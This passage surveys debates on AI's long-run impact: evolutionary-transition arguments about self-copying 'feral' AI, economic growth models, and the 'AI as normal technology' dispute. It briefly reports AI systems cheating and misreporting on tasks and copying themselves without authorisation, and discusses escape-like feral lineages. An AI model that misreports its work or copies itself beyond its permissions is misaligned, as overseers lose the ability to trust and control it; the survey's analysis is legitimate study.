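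In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent needed to be right four times out of five to break even. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another version, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The agents' answers became shorter, and accuracy fell to 10%. Without selection, accuracy drifted up to 67%, so rewording alone can't explain the drop.

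The bad arithmetic in the second market was an unwanted side effect of brevity, because models that write out less working make more mistakes. The result makes Boudry's reassurance less convincing, since people can set the conditions for survival and still breed traits they never chose. However, it isn't evidence of ferality, because the experimenters' program did all the copying and a better payment rule would have fixed the problem.

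Boudry also doubts that today's AI systems are deceptive in any evolutionary sense. He thinks models trained on human writing mostly continue the stories people give them, and that companies train deception out when they find it. This account explains deception in staged scenarios about rogue machines better than it explains the cheating and misreporting that AI systems sometimes show during ordinary tasks. Even so, a Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to leave more descendants than honest ones over many generations, and Boudry sees no such pattern.

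In July 2026 the dispute moved to the journal that had published the original paper. In a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but said the paper overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can go wrong, because testers can only observe how a complex system behaves and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Some AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. They concede that this didn't result from evolution, but they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Because the worst outcome includes the collapse of human society, they want regulation before the danger is obvious.

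If AI did go feral, Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a permanent winner. He agrees with his critics that imperfect attempts to eradicate feral AI would favour the hardiest strains, as antibiotics do with bacteria. They therefore disagree mostly about how near the danger is and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain it. Boudry's comparison with computer viruses would be much less reassuring if feral systems could invent new methods of attack faster than defenders could respond.

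*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes a way to measure how near the transition is. Rana and Singh would check whether a system can create new copies, whether changes persist in those copies, what produces the changes, what determines which copies survive, and what the system can reach in the outside world. A system with all of these properties could become a lineage even if its intelligence were modest. They would also require developers to keep records of descent for high-impact systems.

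### Applying both tests

The two tests give different results for four kinds of change that people often discuss together.

| Change | Does it alter how information is stored and passed on? | Do separate reproducers become parts of one? |
|---|---|---|
| Societies that use language | Yes. Speech and teaching pass on knowledge that genes don't carry. | No. People still reproduce as individuals, and societies rarely have offspring. |
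| A human–AI composite | Yes, if AI systems shaped by parents pass to their children. | Only if people and AI come to reproduce together and can no longer do so apart. |
| Populations of self-copying AI | Yes. Copies can inherit what earlier versions learned. | No. A new lineage appears, but nothing merges. |
| Genetically enhanced people | No. DNA still carries the inheritance. | No. Enhanced people reproduce as people always have. |

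Self-copying AI is the hardest case to classify. Herron's short definition, a new population of evolutionary individuals, seems to cover it. But Herron adds that the new population must emerge from interactions among existing individuals, as when cells form a body. AI that copied itself and competed with people would look more like one of Rainey's transmissible cancers or a second origin of life. Müller and his co-authors mean the latter by a possible "Life 2.0". The individuality test would apply more clearly if many AI agents later merged into a larger system and lost the ability to copy themselves separately.

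Both tests have little to do with the size of a change. If genetic enhancement made every child more intelligent than anyone now alive, science and government might become unrecognisable, yet the new generation would fail both tests. A single superhuman machine that never reproduced would also fail the individuality test, even if it ran the world. Lichens, which are partnerships of different organisms that have become dependent on each other, pass that test. Okasha counts them among the genuine transitions, although their arrival had no comparable effect on the rest of life.

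A major transition needn't be sudden either. Herron thinks most probably take place over geological time, so at any moment we should expect to see many unfinished ones. If families began passing AI systems to their children now, and people and AI slowly became inseparable over thousands of years, the result could clearly qualify as a major transition without any generation noticing it. Vinge's much faster event might not qualify.

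*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023), by Barron, Halina and Klein, offers a better reason to care about transitions, namely that they change what can evolve afterwards. The causes of a transition may be mundane. Chromosomes may have spread because linked genes replicate together and so have less opportunity to compete. They only later made possible the gene networks that more complex organisms depend on. By analogy, just to save money, a company might let its AI agents rewrite and copy themselves, and the important effects might come much later, from whatever those agents became able to evolve.

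A major evolutionary transition doesn't normally remove the older forms of life. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* explains that simpler and more complex levels of organisation come to coexist, and prokaryotes are still the most abundant organisms on Earth. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less optimistic about people and evolving AI. They expect that an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert some of the resources we need to survive, because it would draw on the same ones we do.

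## The view that it would open a new economic era

Farming and industry changed how nearly everyone lived, but they don't meet the biologists' individuality test because people kept reproducing as they always had. They do stand out when change is measured by how long world output takes to double. Some economists think AI could bring another such change, after which output would double every few years or even faster.

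### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson uses the term "growth mode" for a long period in which world output doubles at a roughly steady rate. To look for these modes, he needed figures for world output over two million years, and no economic records exist for most of that time. He started with estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so population is a rough guide to output. For the earliest dates, Hanson used genetic evidence, which suggests that the population two million years ago was only about ten thousand.

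He fitted two formulas to the 54 resulting data points. One adds up several economies, each growing at its own steady rate. The other, which he prefers, also lets an old mode and a new one displace or reinforce each other.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
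| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 18 days to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The last row assumes that the next shift would speed up growth about as much as an earlier one did. Under the preferred formula, each shift made growth roughly 150 to 250 times faster. Hanson counts the start of hunting as a shift from an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. The simple sum gives a wider range because it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller shifts, separated by a mode with a doubling time of 58 years. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

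Hanson suggests this could happen through a fast-growing sector that starts out too small to notice and eventually comes to dominate the economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. The whole economy reached that growth rate much later. He thought computer hardware, which had been doubling every year or two for decades, might be a similar early sign. A new growth mode may also need an economy above a certain size, which would explain why it doesn't arrive sooner.

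### More people, more ideas

Hanson's formulas describe a pattern and say little about its cause. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers one, in a model with two parts. The first is about food and land. If *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population, output is

*Y* = *A* *p*^α,

where α is less than one because extra workers on the same land each add less than the last. When better technology lifts incomes above subsistence, population grows until incomes fall back again. An invention therefore ends up supporting more people at the old standard of living.

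The second part is about inventing. Kremer assumes that everyone has the same chance of coming up with something useful, however many people there are. A plough costs no more to invent if a million farmers copy it than if ten do, so a larger population gets more inventions and everyone can use them all. Technology then grows at a rate *gp*, where *g* stands for the inventiveness of one person. Putting the two parts together gives

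growth rate of population = *gp* / (1 − α).

This is faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant. A population twice as large grows at twice the rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 1,000 years, the next would take 500 and the third 250, and infinitely many doublings would fit within 2,000 years. Nobody expects that to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains that such a model can fit a long stretch of growth well and then fail when a limit begins to matter.

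The model fits most of history surprisingly well. According to Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2% a year.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre. The Americas came second, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, whose people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the probability of the four surviving regions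 matching the predicted order by chance at 1 in 24. That isn't overwhelming evidence, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, but the test doesn't depend on guesses about Stone Age world population.

The loop weakened when people became rich enough to want fewer children. Extra output then raised incomes and no longer added inventors at the old rate. This would explain why growth in the richest countries became steady. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

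### Workers that can be copied

The central idea of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) is that an economy that can manufacture workers doesn't have to wait for them to be born and grow up. If AI can do any job a person can do, output buys more AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas, and Kremer's loop starts again without anyone having more children. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even".

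Their main argument allows for ideas getting harder to find. They use an estimate from American data which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. Growth still accelerates if doubling all workers and machines raises output by more than about 60%, because better ideas make up the difference. In today's economies, doubling both seems to nearly double output.

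The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that small changes in assumptions can reverse such results. In the simplest model of an economy run by machines, growth explodes if returns to capital are slightly above one and eventually fades if they are slightly below it. The 60% figure is a fair answer because it is well below a full doubling. But it depends on research continuing to yield results at the estimated rate, and on land, energy or some other input not becoming scarce first. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is enough land and energy for output to grow about a hundredfold, even without any gain in efficiency.

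They also consider what would happen without any new ideas. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could add AI workers and machines fast enough to grow 30% a year. This result is sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing power. Some estimates are ten times higher, and at 2023 prices they would rule out growth that fast. If hardware prices keep halving every two and a half years, the fall in price would offset that tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, which matters for physical work.

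Governments could refuse to let any of this happen, but Erdil and Besiroglu think they would find it hard to keep refusing. Their example is England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers got both out anyway. But England was trying to keep a technology to itself while using it as fast as possible at home, so its failure is weak evidence of what would happen if many governments wanted to go slowly.

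### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that technology could advance much faster even before AI can do every job, because AI that only speeds up research would be enough. They forecast that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. Their more cautious forecast is a century's worth in a decade, which Forethought, the research group that published the paper, describes as likely "even under conservative assumptions".

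*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cognitive work AI systems can do increases more than twentyfold a year, while the number of human researchers grows slowly. Once AI can meaningfully substitute for those researchers, total research effort should grow at closer to AI's pace. The paper finds that its forecast of a century of progress in a decade holds even if AI systems do not speed up their own improvement, developers stop adding computing power, and gains in the efficiency of algorithms slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the forecast is conditional on developers continuing to scale up AI and on there being no joint agreement to slow down.

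Many AI researchers find something like this plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years after AI began outperforming people at most tasks.

Treating a century of technology as a century of economic growth is inexact, but it helps in comparing the forecasts. At 2% a year, income per person rises about sevenfold in a century. For the same rise to happen in ten years, income would have to grow 22% a year, doubling every three and a half years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but still about ninety times slower than doubling every two weeks.

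The weak point in the argument is the step from more thinking to more technology. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) remarks that although computers can invert matrices very quickly, people must still decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that earlier computers only helped researchers, whereas AI would replace them. Their forecast then depends on how completely AI replaces researchers and how much of research consists of waiting for experiments.

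### Old numbers and few precedents

The figures for ancient output are guesses. Hanson himself calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Because De Long inferred output from population, his output figures aren't independent evidence for the population figures.

Kremer had an answer to part of this. Random errors ought to hide the pattern he found. If the estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year will look too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what his model predicts. He also got similar results from three other sets of population estimates. No plausible error could turn a growth rate of under 0.001% into one of 2%, so the long-run acceleration is real.

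The exact path is much less certain. In Kremer's model, growth speeds up continuously, while in Hanson's it jumps from one steady rate to another. Holden Karnofsky accepts in his Cold Takes post *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that either could explain why growth has been so much faster since the industrial revolution. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* argues that evidence against one particular speed of acceleration is not evidence against acceleration in general.

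A more serious problem with Hanson's forecast is that the record contains only two shifts, to farming and to industry, or three if animal brains count. His estimates also changed a great deal as he revised the model. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time "between one month and four years", but two years later his preferred formula gave about two weeks. In another version of the abstract, he writes that the history only "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

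He tested the formulas using data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth. But the industrial mode was well under way by 1900, so the simple sum's result doesn't show that the formula can predict a new mode, only that it can extend an existing one. With the full data, the preferred formula predicts that the industrial mode would overtake the older economy in 2020, which implies growth of roughly 5.5% a year by then, well above the 3.7% average between 2000 and 2019. The two-week figure comes from this formula and deserves little weight.

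Erdil and Besiroglu's case doesn't need Hanson's pattern to continue. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report by Tom Davidson, points out that models built to explain recent growth also tend to predict explosive growth if machines can substitute for workers very effectively. The argument then depends on how complete that substitution would be, rather than on growth data going back to the Stone Age.

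### The tasks that stay slow

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work instant but doesn't speed up the other 10. The project now takes 10 days, so output per unit of time has risen tenfold, the most that speeding up those 90 days can achieve. If AI did that work a thousand times faster rather than instantly, output would still rise about 9.9-fold. In general, if a fraction *f* of the original time can't be shortened, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/*f*.

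Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the whole American economy. They describe tasks as "weak links", because the scarcest one limits the total. How tightly it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far extra output of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy become free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of

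(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

When σ is 0.5 and *s* is 90%, this gives the same tenfold limit as the project. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise it by less than 1%. Replacing all paid cognitive work with unlimited free thinking would raise output by less than a fifth.

These calculations assume that workers stay on their original tasks, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu assume that freed workers and equipment move to the tasks that remain. In the example, the people who did the first 90 days' work join those doing the last 10. With ten times as many people, the last part takes one day, and output rises a hundredfold. At Jones and Tonetti's lower σ, the tenfold gain shrinks to 2.7-fold, and the hundredfold gain to about 27-fold.

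Whether tenfold or a hundredfold is the better estimate depends on what makes a task slow. More staff can clear a backlog of building inspections, but they can't shorten a five-year follow-up in a drug trial, and a software engineer can't take over an electrician's job next week. Timing also matters, because a hundredfold rise in output averages 30% a year only if it happens within about 18 years.

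Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth is eventually limited by how quickly people get better at those tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, draws the conclusion stated in its title.

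The simulations depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines had begun to do them, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half the estimated pace, most of the measured advantage of machines over people in the private economy disappears.

The two camps are closer than their headline numbers suggest. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, and in his model with Tonetti, growth explodes once the last weak links are gone. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect the largest gains to come late, when AI takes over the final tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, modelling by Davidson, Anton Korinek and others found that AI progress could take off despite bottlenecks if AI automated both software and hardware research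 quickly enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, so this part of the dispute can't yet be settled.

The tasks that still need people would also affect who gets the income. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the owners of machines eventually receive all income if AI can do every task. If 3% of tasks always need a person, nearly all income eventually goes to workers instead, because their labour is the only scarce thing left. Jones also points out that someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one weak link, for instance by hacking the financial system, so dangers could arrive well before the growth does.

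### A new era for the same species

A new economic era can change everything people do without changing the species biologically. If output doubled every three and a half years, it would grow about 140-fold in one human generation, which is far too short a time for natural selection to have much effect on people. They might stop working for a living, move elsewhere and own things nobody can now imagine, while still having children in the usual way.

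The growth models also treat AI workers much like tractors. Someone buys another when it is profitable, and the output is for people to consume. On this view, copying a worker, however many times, does not create a new kind of organism. That would change if the copies began to vary and compete to keep themselves running, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear. World output could then rise sharply while people got little of it.

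## The view that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology

In most growth models, firms adopt AI as soon as it is profitable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption takes decades. They use "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and Narayanan has since described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that will determine its own future and ours.

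The essay describes today's AI, predicts how it will affect the world, and recommends how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They predict the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. They don't try to look much further ahead, and compare our position to the start of the industrial revolution, when someone could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

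### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, borrowing from older research on how technologies spread and from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and business models change to suit them. Most benefits and harms come in the later stages, so speeding up invention wouldn't by itself speed up the effects on society.

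Self-driving cars show how slow the second stage can be. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars took more than two decades to go through a similar loop of practice and improvement, because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing on real roads.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer tool, for detecting sepsis in hospital patients, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The last stage can stall altogether, as it has in air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

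### How factories adopted electricity

Factory electrification is the standard example, and most accounts of it draw on the work of the economic historian Paul David. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to a summary of David's work in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. It took about forty years from the start of the electrical age for electric motors to supply more than half of factories' mechanical power.

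Electric motors worked well by the 1890s, but *We're in 1905* explains that factory owners used them to replace steam engines and left everything else alone. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central shaft that drove every machine through belts, so factories had several floors to keep the shafts short. By the 1920s manufacturers were giving each machine its own motor. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, another summary of David's research, buildings could then be lighter and have a single storey, managers could arrange machines in the order the work required, and one section could stop for repairs without closing the whole plant.

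Productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929, which cut the time productivity would take to double from about 47 years to about 14. Engineers had understood electricity's potential by 1900, but it made no sense to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked, so the best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and metal products. The gains from steam had also been slow to arrive, coming only after 1830 according to the historian Nicholas Crafts, whom the IMF (2025) cites.

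The case is good evidence that a technology can be ready long before its users are, but weaker evidence for a delay of forty years. Much of that delay came from buildings and engines that took decades to wear out, whereas a company can start using a new AI model on the day of its release, though reorganizing its work may still be slow.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think Vinge and Bostrom are wrong to reason from how intelligent a machine might be. They argue that what matters for society is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", and that people have gained most of their power from tools, knowledge and organisations. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) imagines a visitor from the ancient past, to whom we would seem superintelligent even though our biology is no better.

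On this view, an AI that outscores people on every test can gain control of something only if people give it money, access to computer systems and the authority to act. People can refuse, audit what it does, or take the access away. Better AI also makes its users more capable, so Narayanan expects a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, which he thinks people can win.

If power comes from tools, though, an AI system that operates the tools will acquire some of that power, so the argument depends on people continuing to withhold authority from AI even when a competitor might profit by granting it. Narayanan accepts that this will take policy and politics. He says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be "dystopian", whether or not the AI was well behaved. His judgment gives a reason to prevent such a future but does little to show how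 likely it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will far surpass people at most tasks. In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan says that what can limit performance depends on the task. Chess is limited by computation, so machines win easily. Writing has limits of its own, and medical research is limited by missing knowledge, which has to come from trials on patients. The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and events could prove either prediction wrong.

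### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The project's team responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, or between about 2027 and 2035. After that, they think, arguments about what AI can't do will no longer apply.

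The AI Futures Project says that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors and lawyers had started consulting chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve, partly because a general-purpose assistant is as easy to consult as a junior colleague. The project's scenario depends mostly on how AI companies, governments and armed forces use AI. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, which the project considers a serious gap because governments may refuse to slow AI down while they fear a military rival.

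The reply also questions the speed limits. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. Future AI systems might learn from far fewer examples than today's do. The reply also argues that there is no reason to assume the best human performance is close to the best possible. In 1980, a critic could have mistaken the accuracy of pundits' forecasts for the limit. Forecasting improved when researchers identified unusually good forecasters to use in place of pundits, and again when they found better ways to combine many people's forecasts.

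Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that gradual progress can still be very fast, because exponential growth is gradual too.

### How fast people are adopting AI

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that the reply "mostly talks past us". On forecasting, for example, they wrote that they had never claimed human biology sets the limit. Better data, training and tools all improve human forecasts, and AI will be one of the tools. This is fair, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because a test would have to fix in advance how much AI the human team could use.

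The disagreement is partly about how much people already use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, twice the share who had used personal computers three years after those went on sale, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

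Both sets of figures can be right, because the first counts people who have used AI at all and the second measures how much of their working time involves it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a new capability available, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. For example, nearly a year after ChatGPT's slower and more capable "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. Diffusion is the better guide to how AI affects the whole economy.

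The view that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology is a poor guide to the AI Futures Project's scenario, which requires only a few organisations to adopt AI deeply. The AI companies have already done so. AI came to do most of Anthropic's coding in under a year and a half, while electric motors took four decades to supply half of factory power.

### Whether electricity is the right comparison

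Better surveys wouldn't fully settle the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about which past events to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor start from earlier general-purpose technologies and want strong reasons before expecting AI to be different. The journalist Derek Thompson lists financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period without effective safety rules among the normal parts of this history. But Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also gives the obvious objection that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into more advanced machines such as fighter jets.

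The AI Futures Project prefers to reason from the trend in AI itself. It cites a March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated the growth in cases, while others trusted the historical record, in which most scares turn out to be minor. The first group was right. One example can't show that extrapolation is generally better, and the project itself mentions the unfounded panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

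The comparison with electricity is weakest at the last stage. An electric motor couldn't design the new single-storey factory, retrain the workers or negotiate with the building inspector, but a capable AI system might help with all of these, and the AI Futures Project expects it to. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles, such as the wait for results in a drug trial, come from outside the technology. Each answer is convincing for some obstacles, so it is probably a mistake to assume a single speed for diffusion.

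Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their basic framework, that AI affects society when people deploy it and that many limits on its effects are external, almost tautological. The AI Futures Project could accept the first point without changing its scenario. The contested claim is that the limits will hold for decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related objection to the name. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows AI to become able to replace people in much of what they do over the next few decades.

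### What changed in 2026

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They said their framework would hold even if this happened, but added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this caveat part of the main argument. He told the Seoul audience that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He now thought companies could achieve some form of self-improvement in the laboratory.

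He still doesn't expect it to put everyone out of work. He distinguishes between self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and argues that none implies another. An AI system might make its successor faster and cheaper, which is easy to measure, without making it more creative. He expects the economic transformation to take a couple of decades, and thinks today's models might already be good enough to cause it.

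Narayanan uses software as his test case. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product the company can take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the job, so if it took no time, a team would finish projects only one and a half times as fast. This is why AI can write most of the code at a leading laboratory without replacing its engineers.

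He also reported that AI agents had become much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time at seven tasks out of ten, in which case a firm can give it only those seven. Another agent with the same accuracy might fail at any task three times in ten, and it would complete ten tasks in a row less than 3% of the time.

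In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement and study what slows AI's effects. They describe a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

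Ten days later, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines, written in a language that lets computers check every step. In July Narayanan had said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the flashes of insight behind great discoveries, with possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. That claim now looks too confident, at least for mathematics. The result still fits the distinction between checkable and open-ended work, because formal proofs are among the easiest things to check.

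That distinction may be less reassuring than it seems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's warning that similar methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Narayanan would answer that only parts of AI research can be tested so cleanly. The dispute depends more on how large those parts are than on the theorem.

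Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter in May 2026 that slow adoption offers no protection against deliberate harm, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt. A criminal with a new hacking tool can use it at once, so safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. They want governments to strengthen defences throughout society, and they think restrictions on who may have powerful AI have major drawbacks and are hard to enforce.

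### Evidence that would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing product nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns effects and not capabilities. Several other observations should count against it:

- Expert reviewers regularly accept open-ended research that AI agents produced alone, and progress in AI speeds up as a result.
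- Hospitals, banks or governments let general-purpose agents make high-stakes decisions unsupervised within a few years. Narayanan says that for now an agent can be general-purpose, automated or used where the stakes are high, but not all three.
- Firms reorganise around AI in two or three years, with AI doing much of the reorganising.
- AI clearly beats well-equipped human teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

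A slow change in the wider economy wouldn't count for much against the AI Futures Project, whose scenario begins inside a few organisations. These would:

- AI does nearly all the research at the leading companies, yet their models improve no faster than before.
- The year 2035 passes without a loop of self-improvement.
- Governments and armed forces that adopt AI boldly gain no lasting advantage over more cautious rivals.
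- Learning from real-world experience stays slow, so that each new use of AI needs years of careful trials, as driving did.

The first item in each list is likely to come soonest, because AI companies have already automated so much of their own work. It may also be the hardest for outsiders to observe. When hospitals and banks change how they operate, there is public evidence of it, but AI companies can keep secret their best models and what those models contribute to research.

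## The view that human minds will be amplified too

Narayanan expects that people who use AI will stay ahead of AI acting alone. In 1993 Vinge went further and predicted that raising human intelligence would be a "much easier road" to superhuman minds than building a machine mind from scratch.

More than thirty years later, Vinge seems to have been wrong that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI. No drug, implant or genetic treatment has made anyone more intelligent than the most intelligent people already were, while AI systems finish research tasks that take experts days. But the two approaches overlap, because Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as amplification and expected advances in AI to contribute to it. By that standard, a scientist who gets more done with a chatbot lends some support to his view.

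### People working with AI

Vinge suggested letting teams of a person and a computer enter chess tournaments, to learn how the two could play better together than either could alone. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years afterwards a person with a computer could beat the best programs playing alone. Programs then improved so much that a human partner added little.

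Research is much less confined than chess, and people still contribute a good deal to it. For example, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together. But during 2026 AI took over a fast-growing share of AI research with only high-level supervision, so the human contribution to some teams may be shrinking quickly.

In 2010 Vinge relayed the writer David Brin's idea of how such a partnership might eventually work. The computer would act as an extra layer of the brain and do most of the processing, while the person supplied the desires and goals. People would stay in charge only as long as they controlled the computer. Someone who rents extra intelligence from a company loses it when the company closes the account, whereas an advantage from genes or upbringing lasts for life.

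### Brain interfaces

A direct link between brain and computer might make the partnership closer. Vinge thought in 1993 that a link carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose from menus. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but engineers would need to understand the fine wiring of vision and place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely.

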